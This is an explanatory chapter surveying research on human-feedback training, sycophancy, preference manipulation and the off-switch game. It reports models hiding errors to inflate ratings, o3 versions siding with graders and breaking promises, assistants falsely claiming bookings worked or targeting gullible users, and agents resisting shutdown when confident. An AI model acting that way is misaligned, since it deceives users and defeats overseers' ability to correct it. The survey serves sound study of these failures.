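Users' approval of GPT-4o was misleading because of how the model had changed. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a similar mismatch in ordinary use. They used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025, so that nobody had to read them. They looked for three ways a conversation could lead someone away from the truth or from their own values.

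| Risk | Example | Severe risk | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a user's delusion | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgements | a user lets Claude decide who is right or wrong | 0.01–0.1% | none found |
| Distorted actions | a user lets Claude make personal decisions | 0.01–0.1% | 0.018% |

The most common severe risk appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. The last column probably omits many cases, because the researchers could count only people who revealed in the same conversation what they had come to believe or do.

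Some of these people had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote for them, then returned to say they regretted it. The researchers quote the phrase "I should have listened to my own intuition". People who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept believing them, and some had acted on them by ending relationships or cancelling subscriptions.

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-ups than the average conversation. Even conversations in which a user had clearly adopted a false belief got above-average ratings. Ratings were well below average when a user had acted against her own values, partly because expressions of regret were one of the signs the classifier used to identify these conversations.

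The researchers suggest that short-term approval may conflict with people's longer-term interests, but also that the ratings may reflect "a robust human desire to defer". Someone who hates writing difficult messages may gladly hand the job over and not regret it. In that case her thumbs-up is good evidence of what she wants, and an agent that kept sending her back to her own feelings would serve her badly. A desire to defer is a plausible explanation for many of the decisions and moral questions that people handed over, but a much less plausible one for false beliefs, since people normally defer to an adviser because they expect the adviser to be right.

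The study can't show which reading is correct. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious one. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. The classifier was within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but that is a fairly lenient test because the scale has only four levels, from "none" to "severe".

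Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would share users' preference for risky answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit risky answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used one of Anthropic's reward models to score them. Choosing the highest-scoring answers neither raised nor lowered the share of risky ones by much. Anthropic had trained this reward model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, which may explain why its scores didn't lean towards risky answers as users' thumbs-ups did.

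### Raters who see only part of the work

Flattery works on people who could in principle notice it. Raters judging agents also can't see much of the work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adapts the mathematics of comparisons to raters who see only part of what happened. The modeled rater forms a belief about the rest and prefers whichever result has the higher expected value under that belief. The standard method treats these choices as if the rater had seen everything, so it trains the agent to do what looks best.

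In one example, an agent installs software and the rater sees only a log. The agent can hide any error messages from the installation. If nothing about the software appears in the log, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure.

Suppose the installation works half the time. Success is worth 10 to the user, a failure she knows about is worth −5, a hidden failure −8, and skipping the step 0. When the log shows nothing, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that a failure was hidden, so she values an empty log at 0.1 × −8 = −0.8.

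| What the agent does | Average true value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 1 | 4.6 |
| Skips the step | 0 | −0.8 |

Training on her choices would teach the agent to hide errors unless she believed that a silent log had more than a 62.5% chance of concealing a failure. If she reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaved, she would recognise a silent log as a failure and the problem would disappear. Lang and colleagues consider these conditions unrealistic.

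They call this behaviour "deceptive inflation". A suspicious rater can cause the opposite problem, "overjustification". In their second example, a successful installation leaves no message by default. If the rater tends to assume that silence means the agent did nothing, the agent gets better ratings by producing a long log that the rater would rather not read. They compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting on what she did last week, leaving her adviser no time to discuss next steps.

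Their main theorem covers cases in which the agent that looks best to the rater is not the best agent. It assumes that the same events always look the same to her. Compared with the best agent, the one that looks best must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. This follows because it looks better but is worse, so the gap between how good it looks and how good it is must be larger than the best agent's. That gap equals the rater's average overestimate minus her average underestimate, so she must overestimate this agent more or underestimate it less.

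The obvious remedy is to account for what raters can see and what they believe about what they can't. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters in four versions of their examples, all of which the standard method got wrong. The agent learned the best behaviour in three, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, even perfect knowledge of the rater's beliefs was not enough, because a successful installation looks the same to her whether or not the agent was set to hide errors. It is therefore impossible to tell from her choices whether she would mind the difference. This is a milder version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, since several accounts of what she wants fit everything she does.

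The examples are deliberately simple, but Lang and colleagues cite experiments by Wen and colleagues, also from 2024, as evidence that training on ratings from people with limited information or time can produce deceptive behaviour. A user's thumbs-up has the same weakness when a chatbot has searched the web, because the user usually hasn't read the pages it found.

### Siding with the grader

A model can learn habits that raters happen to reward without knowing anything about raters. A more capable model may infer that something is scoring it and aim for the score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. In one example, a user asked a model for a random odd number. The prompt also contained stray data suggesting that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

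Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a model that aims to help the user and one that aims for a high score behave identically whenever the grader rewards helping the user. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles and memos in which graders reward one style of code and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If both copies write code in the style their documents attribute to graders, the model is following the grader's preference over the user's.

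The researchers applied this test to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved during a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more strongly against users and against OpenAI's leadership. When the documents set users against leadership, the results changed comparatively little during training. This suggests the models hadn't simply become more responsive to anything they read in the documents.

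Another test used honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise if the grader rewards honesty |
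|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version could behave very honestly, but whether it did depended mostly on what it thought would score well. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports a similar pattern in a second test, about falsifying records. The growth in reward-seeking was less clear in some of the coding tasks, and the researchers don't know why.

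These results are only indirect evidence about human approval, because the grader in the documents was an automated program that scores code. OpenAI did not release these versions of o3 to the public. But a model can also learn to anticipate a human rater, and Højmark and colleagues count any monitor of a deployed model as a kind of grader. An agent that has learned to anticipate its graders might respect a person's veto only when it expects her to be watching. Retraining may not help, because the agent can learn what a particular grader rewards without learning to pursue what the developer intended.

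### In defence of feedback

Developers turned to human feedback because the alternatives were worse. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces it as a replacement for reward functions written by hand, such as the points in the boat-racing game. Someone comparing two clips of that race would probably have noticed that one boat never finished. Most people can also recognise a tactful email, even though nobody has a formula for writing one. Shapira and colleagues' tests also support feedback to some extent. On 60 to 70% of questions that contained a user's mistake, the reward models gave higher scores to answers that corrected it, and selecting for high scores made the answers more truthful.

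Most developers also no longer train for approval alone. OpenAI says its reward signals consider whether an answer is correct, safe, consistent with its published principles and liked by users. Sharma and colleagues note that developers now often use training data generated from such written principles too, though human feedback remains central. Other signals can limit flattery, but only if they carry enough weight. GPT-4o became more flattering after OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, even though its training already used several other signals. *CharacterFlywheel* kept predicted thumbs-ups as one of several scores for choosing among answers. That probably limits the damage, although choosing the highest-scoring answer also amplifies any bias in the scores.

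A third defence is for developers to ask for feedback later, when people know how things turned out. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models designed around people's well-being, argues that ratings from a single session reward answers that feel supportive at the time, even if they make later outcomes worse. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

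Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, tried collecting later ratings with a browser extension. The extension prompted eight people to rate their chatbot conversations, then prompted them again when they opened an email that seemed related, such as a booking confirmation. Over two weeks, they rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Their trust in the answers changed in 40 cases, and in 32 of those it fell. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that it was no longer in force.

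The fall in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), but the changes in relevance, accuracy, clarity and harmfulness were not. With five measures and eight people, one result just under the usual threshold is weak evidence. Most of the conversations were about homework, and an email on the same subject doesn't prove that anyone had acted on the advice. The researchers didn't train a model on the later ratings, so the study can't show whether that would make a model less sycophantic.

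Delaying ratings can fail even when people learn the outcome. The traveller's tight connections each leave her $30 worse off on average, but she makes 85% of them. If she rates each trip by how it went, 85% of her ratings will be thumbs-ups, and the agent would learn to keep booking tight connections. To learn to avoid them, it would need ratings that reflect how much better or worse off each trip left her, and enough ratings to include some missed flights. Delay also doesn't help people who never find out that they were misled, as with many of the false beliefs in the Claude study.

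Developers can also give raters more information before they judge, but raters can do worse when an AI helps provide it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes two questions that three people answered correctly without help and three others with AI assistance all got wrong. On one, the assistant rated the wrong answer as much more likely, and the assisted group chose it, though with less confidence than the unassisted group had in the right answer. The researchers picked these two cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often assistance does harm.

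Lang and colleagues mention a cheaper compromise that combines many quick ratings with a few from people who have seen everything the agent did. This would suit flight bookings, since a complete record of a booking is short. A rater who saw the other available flights and how often passengers miss the connection in Chicago could judge the agent's choice without waiting to see whether the traveller caught her plane.

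## What if the agent changes what the person wants?

A rater who sees the complete record of a booking still judges it by what she wants at the time. If the agent's earlier choices have changed what she wants, she may sincerely approve of a trip she would have refused a year before. An agent whose target is her satisfaction can therefore score just as well by changing her preferences to match what it can easily find, which is sometimes easier than finding a trip she already wants.

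When an agent pursues an incomplete goal, the person can at least notice that the result isn't what she wanted. But if the agent changes what she wants to match the result, she has no reason to complain.

### How easily wants move

A five-minute text conversation can change a person's preference, at least for a while. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a stranger, then randomly assigned them to one. Afterward, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Those who chose AI after talking to it included some people who had originally wanted a human. In a separate 28-day study with OpenAI, daily conversations shifted people's preferences from humans toward AI, but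 only when the conversations turned personal.

Much of this could be ordinary learning. People found the AI more supportive than they had expected, so many were correcting a mistaken forecast. People who had asked for an AI but talked to a human also became more willing to choose a human.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports results that are harder to explain as learning. In the study, 2,028 British adults talked to a language model every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity so that it either sought a relationship with the user or avoided one. People initially rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but the gap shrank to 4 points. Users of these versions still became more attached, and ended about 6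 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than users of the colder versions. Their emotional and social health was no better. An agent scored on whether people come back would be rewarded for the extra demand, even though its appeal was fading.

These effects are modest. In a parallel trial, a single conversation had no detectable effect on demand for companionship a month later, so the change that Shi and colleagues measured right after a chat may fade.

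### Which self should judge?

Standard methods give a person one fixed reward function, so they can't represent any of this. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add a variable, θ (theta), for the person's state of mind. It covers her preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how she judges an outcome, and each value of θ has its own reward function. Whenever the agent acts, the outside world and θ can both change:

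- the next situation and the next θ depend on the current situation, the current θ and the agent's action

The agent influences the person if θ develops differently than it would have if the agent had done nothing. A target creates an incentive to influence her if every best way of pursuing it involves influencing her.

Suppose an agent books the traveller's holidays for two years. She likes walking holidays, and they wouldn't change her tastes. She has always dreamed of sailing across an ocean, but a sailing course in the first year would turn her against boats before the crossing in the second. She disapproves of gambling, but one gambling cruise would make her love it. Each cell gives her score for the first holiday, then for the second.

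| Plan | Judged by her at the start | Judged by her in year two | Each holiday judged by her that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Sailing | 4 + 10 = 14 | −3 − 3 = −6 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| Gambling cruises | −8 − 8 = −16 | 9 + 9 = 18 | −8 + 9 = 1 |

She would choose sailing at the start and the cruises at the end, but walking comes out best if she judges each holiday as she takes it. Carroll and colleagues get a similar three-way split from an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would be unhappy as one.

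There is a reason to favor each answer. The initial self hired the agent, the final self has lived through both holidays, and judging each holiday at the time counts her experience as she has it. But walking wins on that last measure only because the agent plans for two years. Over five years, walking would score 25 and the cruises would score 28, from −8 in the first year and 9 in each of the other four.

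Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a person who has two possible tastes and can switch permanently from one to the other. If her average score after the switch can be higher than anything the agent could achieve without it, an agent that judges moment by moment and plans far enough ahead has an incentive to cause the switch. Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem. A site that plans only one step ahead will serve clickbait, because the loss of trust comes later.

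### Eight rules and their failures

Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what an aligned agent should maximise.

| Rule | Who judges the outcome | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | the person as she is at each moment | rewards changing her if it pays off later |
| Final | the person as she ends up | ignores all her earlier objections |
| Initial | the person as she started | can hold her to old wants, or make her miserable pursuing them |
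| Natural shifts | the person she would have become without the agent | gives up on helping her improve on that, and can still lead to unwanted influence |
| Constrained | the person at each moment, but the agent may not alter how she develops | often leaves the agent nothing to do |
| Myopic | the person now, looking one step ahead | still permits quick tricks such as clickbait |
| Privileged | one version of her that the designers trust | someone has to pick that version |
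| Unanimous | every version of her that could come about | often permits only inaction |

The unanimous rule, their own proposal, lets the agent act only if every possible version of the person would be at least as well off as without the agent. In the holiday example, suppose every version of the woman would give staying at home a 0, and the version who loves gambling would give a walking holiday −2. The agent then can't book even the walking holidays, because they would be worse for a version of her who would exist only if it had booked the cruises.

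They conclude that every rule either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be of much use. The examples are tiny, so they prove that each rule can fail but not how often it would. The analysis also makes the agent's task easier than it would be in practice, because it assumes the agent knows every version of the person and what would bring each one about. Real agents would have to learn this. According to *Long-term Measurements* (2026), most methods for training and testing language models don't represent changing preferences at all.

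Current practice roughly resembles some of these rules. Carroll and colleagues liken recommendation systems to the real-time rule because these systems count clicks as they happen. They liken the final rule to training in which people compare finished answers. An agent that learns someone's preferences once and then pursues them follows the initial rule. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) simulates the resulting lock-in, with each assistant pulling its user's values toward its record of her past values. If the assistant is slow to update that record, it pulls her toward values she no longer holds.

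### Finding the people who can be moved

An agent can raise its score by influencing only some people. In 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). In one test, users asked the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The users couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the assistant mentioned it, so the assistant learned to say the booking had worked.

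The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the assistant learned to talk users out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users who decide not to travel no longer mind having no ticket.

Another test used therapy-style conversations. Only 2% of the simulated users rewarded the assistant for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use, and their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the assistant. The assistant learned to encourage these users and gave everyone else proper advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the models' scores on such tests but did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when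 those examples made up 75% of the data.

Real people may not reveal so clearly that they are easy to influence. Williams and colleagues report that the targeting also appeared when the descriptions didn't call anyone gullible, but their simulated users were still simpler than real ones. Their largest model had 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. But an agent with access to years of someone's email would have much more information about that person than a short description provides.

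Later studies test parts of this result. The study of Claude conversations found that real users gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or choices, so the incentive exists outside simulations. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models take advantage of what a customer reveals about herself. It gave 15 models a hidden instruction to promote whichever of two options the model normally advised against. In one case, an airline customer said money was extremely tight and asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund all 20 times without the instruction, but with it, the model cited her tight finances as a reason to take the voucher.

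Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the option they were told to, and 12 used customers' distress or money troubles to do it. Among the nine openly available models, the instruction increased exploitation of money troubles by 10.4 percentage points more for customers who had them than for matched customers who said money was no issue. For distress, the difference was 6.7 points. The one model that didn't comply, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, promoted the option in at most 2.1% of replies, so a capable model need not follow such instructions.

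These models were following instructions, so the experiment can't show whether training on feedback would teach them to do the same, but it does show that most of them already can. Jiang and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which advisers with a hidden objective raised the odds of real people choosing the worse option by a factor of five to eight. People still rated these advisers as helpful, so training on ratings would reinforce their behavior.

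The split between the 2% of users who are susceptible and the 98% who are not is probably too simple. In *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026), people's susceptibility varied with the wording and context of a message. Appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects, and some effects lasted at least a week. The traveller might resist a sales pitch on Monday but give in on Friday night after a cancelled flight, and an agent could learn to wait for such moments.

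### Sour grapes

When Williams and colleagues' booking assistant couldn't get its users the ticket, it persuaded them that they didn't want to go, much like the fox in Aesop's fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster used "adaptive preferences" for wants that people unconsciously adjust to fit what they can get. He argued that satisfying such wants is a poor measure of how well things are going. If it were a good measure, taking away people's options until they stopped minding would count as improving their lives. He contrasted adaptive preferences with "character planning", in which people deliberately try to change what they want.

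Elster also suggested that we can tell adaptation from learning because adaptation tends to reverse when the lost options return. Suppose an agent shows the traveller only beach hotels because it can't book mountain lodges, which take reservations only by phone. After three years she says she prefers the beach. If she goes back to the mountains as soon as lodges appear in her results, her preference was probably an effect of the agent's limits. If she still chooses the beach after seeing both, she may have come to like it.

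In his 2009 paper *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences*, Donald Bruckner replied that it is often perfectly rational to fit one's wants to one's circumstances. A runner with ruined knees who comes to love swimming has not deceived herself, and nobody should tell her that she really wants to run. Bruckner thinks it matters whether the person endorses the new preference on reflection.

Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum worried more about people who have adapted to poverty or subordination and report being content. Such people might endorse their preferences too, so Serene Khader proposed in 2011 to look at what a preference is for. On her account, a preference is suspect if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and she would probably give it up in better ones.

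The traveller's new love of gambling could pass Elster's test, because she still prefers the cruises when walking holidays are on offer. This use of the test isn't quite fair, since Elster treated addiction and manipulation as separate problems. Her gambling could also pass Bruckner's test if she is happy with the person she has become. Khader's account is the most likely to catch it, but only because it includes a view of what is good for people that doesn't depend on their current wants.

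### Governing the change

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose that developers should govern how an agent changes people's preferences instead of having it satisfy the preferences they hold at one moment. They argue that influence is unavoidable, because people form many of their wants through the tools and media they use. The agent would still pursue its best estimate of the person's well-being, but only in ways that meet five constraints:

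- **Inner coherence:** it doesn't set her urges, goals and deeper values too much at odds with one another.
- **Reflective endorsement:** she doesn't look back on the whole course of events with too much regret.
- **Bounded influence:** it doesn't move her preferences too far or too fast, compared with a baseline such as life without the agent.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it doesn't make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.
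- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure it is of what she wants, the more of her options it keeps open.

Reflective endorsement wouldn't stop the gambling cruises, because it relies on the judgment of her final self, who is delighted with them. Bounded influence would stop them if the limit were strict enough, but the same limit could prevent an agent from helping a gambler quit. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention works badly when someone's existing wants come from addiction or discrimination. They leave others to settle the limits, the baseline and how to measure a change in preferences, and they haven't yet tried the approach on a real system.

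Two examples from Carroll and colleagues show why these choices are hard. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if the agent shows him some, he will come to believe them and want more. Diana is slumped on the sofa and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but if it does, she will feel energised and be glad of the nudges. Most people would want the agent to leave Bob alone, and many would want it to nudge Diana.

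Carroll and colleagues give Bob's and Diana's cases the same numbers. At first, both people score being left alone at 10 and the agent's influence at −100. Once influenced, they score being left alone at −100 and further influence at 100. A rule based only on people's reward functions and how they change must therefore treat Bob and Diana alike.

Constructive alignment can distinguish the two cases because it also tracks beliefs. Conspiracy theories make Bob's beliefs less accurate, whereas a nudge to exercise need not mislead Diana. This is an improvement, but it relies on factual accuracy, a standard that doesn't come from either person's preferences. Tracking beliefs also wouldn't help a traveller who knows the odds at roulette and has come to love the game anyway.

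Her preferences about her own preferences, which Sen called metarankings, don't supply the missing standard, because the agent can change them too. Before the cruise, she would have said she never wanted to become a gambler. Afterward, she may be glad she became one, and someone must still decide which metaranking counts. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget that and order her some. Her first request was explicitly about how to treat the second, but it doesn't settle whether she may change her mind.

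Kanwal and Tran accept that alignment remains "underdetermined" until someone decides which changes count as improvements. One possible standard is what the person would want if she were better informed. They also suggest that the requirements should grow with an agent's influence. An agent that buys one ticket to Washington could do without most of them, because it has little opportunity to change the traveller. If an agent chose all her holidays for ten years, it would need them, and whoever set its limits would have to decide which changes are good for her.

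## Does it help if the agent is unsure what the person wants?

An agent that doesn't try to change what a person wants can still be wrong about what she wants. Stuart Russell, who helped to introduce inverse reinforcement learning, argues in *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book for general readers, that designers should make the agent unsure. It would aim for whatever the person wants, start out uncertain what that is, and treat everything she says or does as evidence. If he is right, such an agent has good reason to ask questions and to let people stop it.

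### A reward that only the person knows

The mathematical version comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a group that includes Russell. They describe a game with two players, a person and an agent, who act in the same surroundings. In each round, both receive the same reward:

- reward = R(situation, person's action, agent's action; θ)

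θ stands for what the person wants. She knows θ, but the agent starts with only a probability for each possible value and revises these probabilities as it watches her. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game. θ stays fixed, so the game doesn't cover people whose wants change, like the traveller who came to love gambling.

Sharing someone's reward is different from copying her wants. If a person makes coffee every morning, a robot can infer that she wants coffee. The robot should then want her to have coffee, rather than want coffee for itself.

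The shared reward also gives both players a reason to communicate, although communicating earns no reward itself. In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. A robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If a paperclip is worth 0.51 to her and a staple 0.49, on her own she would make two paperclips. A robot that took her choice at face value would know that she prefers paperclips but not by how much, so it would make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

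Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them. The paperclip example shows why people might act differently when they have a helper, and designers should expect this.

### Letting her switch it off

An agent with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether uncertainty about the goal removes this reason. In the game, the agent is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, without giving the person a chance to stop it. It can propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the agent off. Or it can switch itself off.

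Suppose the traveller's agent has found a cheap nonrefundable ticket with a night in Chicago. It estimates a 60% chance that the ticket is worth 10 to her, and a 40% chance that it is worth −8 because she would hate the stopover. Its options are then worth:

- buying at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−8) = 2.8
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting, if she always judges correctly: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best because she stops the agent exactly when it would have done harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. They compare this to the standard result in decision theory that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average. Her decision gives the agent information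 because it depends on what the ticket is worth to her, whereas a power cut that was equally likely to stop good and bad purchases would give it none.

People also make mistakes. If the traveller judges wrongly with probability e, whatever the ticket is really worth to her, waiting is worth:

- 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.4 × (−8) × e = 6 − 9.2e

This is more than 2.8 only if e is below about 0.35. The limit falls quickly as the agent becomes more confident.

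| Agent's estimate that she wants the ticket | Buying at once | Waiting, if she never errs | Waiting pays if she errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.8 | 6 | 35% |
| 80% | 6.4 | 8 | 17% |
| 95% | 9.1 | 9.5 | 4% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | never pays |

An agent that is certain what the person wants gains nothing by waiting for her decision, and loses if she makes any mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a version where the agent estimates the person's utility from a signal she sends. If she sometimes makes mistakes, the agent leaves its off switch alone only when it is uncertain about her utility.

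Sometimes the agent should act without waiting for the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has a good enough estimate of what it should do, and a toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

Making the agent as unsure as possible doesn't solve the problem. An agent that considers all of 200 itineraries equally likely to suit the traveller would wait for her approval, but it wouldn't know which one to propose. In the paper's simulations, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Adding more uncertainty to make it defer made it less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

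In this game the off switch is a check, but the agent respects it only because the person's decision whether to use it is also evidence of what she wants. If the agent no longer expects to learn anything from her decision, it has no reason to wait for it. The main objections to the proposal describe ways this could happen.

### An agent that starts out wrong

People want an off switch largely in case the designers have made a mistake. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a mistake can also remove the agent's reason to respect the switch. In its example, a safe action is worth 1 to the person, and a risky one is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer got a plus or minus sign wrong, which makes the agent believe the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. The faulty agent is still unsure what she wants, but it prefers the risky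 action in both cases, so nothing she says can change its choice. She loses 50 in 5% of cases, and this expected loss is larger than the most she can expect to gain from all the other cases combined.

Programming the agent to shut down whenever she orders it to would fix the problem in this example. She could then ask for the safe action and stop any agent that ignored her, which is worth 0.9 on average. But if a faulty agent can reach its goal by a route where she can't stop it, it will. Carey also considers rewarding the agent for shutting down. If the reward is too large, even a working agent will switch itself off. If the reward exactly makes up for what the agent loses by stopping, the result depends on whether the agent happens to do slightly better by avoiding the switch or by leaving it alone.

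Carey would prefer an off switch that works as long as one small, verified part of the program is correct, even if the agent's beliefs about people are wrong. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* makes deference a separate value that always outranks the agent's task, so the agent defers even when it expects to learn nothing from the person. Another value protects people's access to the switch. Nayebi proves that such an agent accepts correction in the off-switch game, even when neither side can see everything.

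An agent can also be impossible to correct even when it has no bug. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe a person and a robot who take turns adding blocks to a small structure. The robot is more than two-thirds sure that she wants an L-shape, but she wants a different shape, which requires her to put the next block at the side. The L needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. If she puts hers on top, the robot completes the L. If she puts it at the side, the robot reasons that someone building an L would have done the same half the time, so her move only doubles the odds that she wants the other shape. If the robot started with a 30% chance of that, it now puts it at 46%, which is still less than half, so it completes the L.

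She has no move that would stop it, but she would have one if the robot assumed that she chooses her moves partly to inform it. The robot would then reason that someone who wanted the L could have made this clear by putting the block on top, so a block at the side must mean she wants the other shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in games where every goal has its own telltale action, a person can steer a robot that reasons this way to any goal, whatever the robot believed at first.

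Critics worry that such a robot would misread people who aren't trying to teach it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it would at least respond more to what people do. For the traveller's agent, the best assumption probably depends on the signal. She gives instructions to inform the agent, so it makes sense to ask why she mentioned one thing and not another. That question makes less sense for her old bookings, which she made without any agent in mind.

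### An agent that has finished learning

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game, the person's decision is the agent's only source of information about what she wants. An agent with other sources might disable the switch, learn what she wants from them, and then decide for itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute consider this a basic flaw in the proposal and call it the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) contains an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Russell.

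In the ticket example, an agent that had learned for certain whether the traveller wanted the ticket would average 6 without consulting her. Waiting for her decision would gain it nothing, and would lower its average if she ever made a mistake. This is harmless if what it learned is true. The objection is that an agent that learns by a faulty method can end up confident and wrong, and would then have no reason to let her veto its choice. If it expects to know enough to act alone soon, it may also resist being switched off in the meantime.

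Suppose, for example, that an agent mistakes the traveller's habit of taking tight connections for a preference and becomes 99% sure that she wants another one, with the same payoffs of 10 and −8. Waiting for her approval would then be better than acting without it only if she made mistakes less than about 0.8% of the time.

Russell replies that an agent should become certain of something false only if its designers gave the truth a probability of zero at the start. If they allow for a wide enough range of wants, the agent will stay cautious, ask permission and keep observing. He adds that if it ends up with a goal that is wrong by 0.1%, people would still get at least 99.9% of what they could have had, which is probably far more than they would achieve without help. Russell also considers an agent that avoids shutdown to keep watching people. He points out that watching is also an action,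 so unless the agent is sure that watching is harmless, it has a reason to let people stop that too.

Yudkowsky answers that an agent stops investigating when it expects that learning more won't be worth the effort, which can happen well before it is certain. He thinks any learning rule we currently know how to write would by then have settled on something far from what people want. An agent with a perfect rule would do what people want, but it still wouldn't let anyone edit the rule, so if the rule were imperfect, nobody could correct it.

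The blogger Scott Alexander concludes that the disagreement depends on whether an agent could end up with a wrong model of what people want that nothing can correct. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem gives Yudkowsky some support, because it shows that a sensible account of a person and its exact reverse can both fit everything she does. An agent that gave both accounts some probability at the start would stay unsure between them, but her veto couldn't show it which was right, because the reversed account would explain the veto too. Russell's proposal therefore still needs roughly correct assumptions about how people's wants produce their behaviour.

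The objection is less worrying for an agent that books flights, because the agent will probably never finish learning what the traveller wants. Her sister gets engaged, or her back gets worse, and the traveller usually knows before the agent does. As long as the agent expects such changes, it has a reason to consult her. It is most likely to overrule her on long-standing habits, where it has the most evidence but may have misunderstood it.

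### When each knows something the other doesn't

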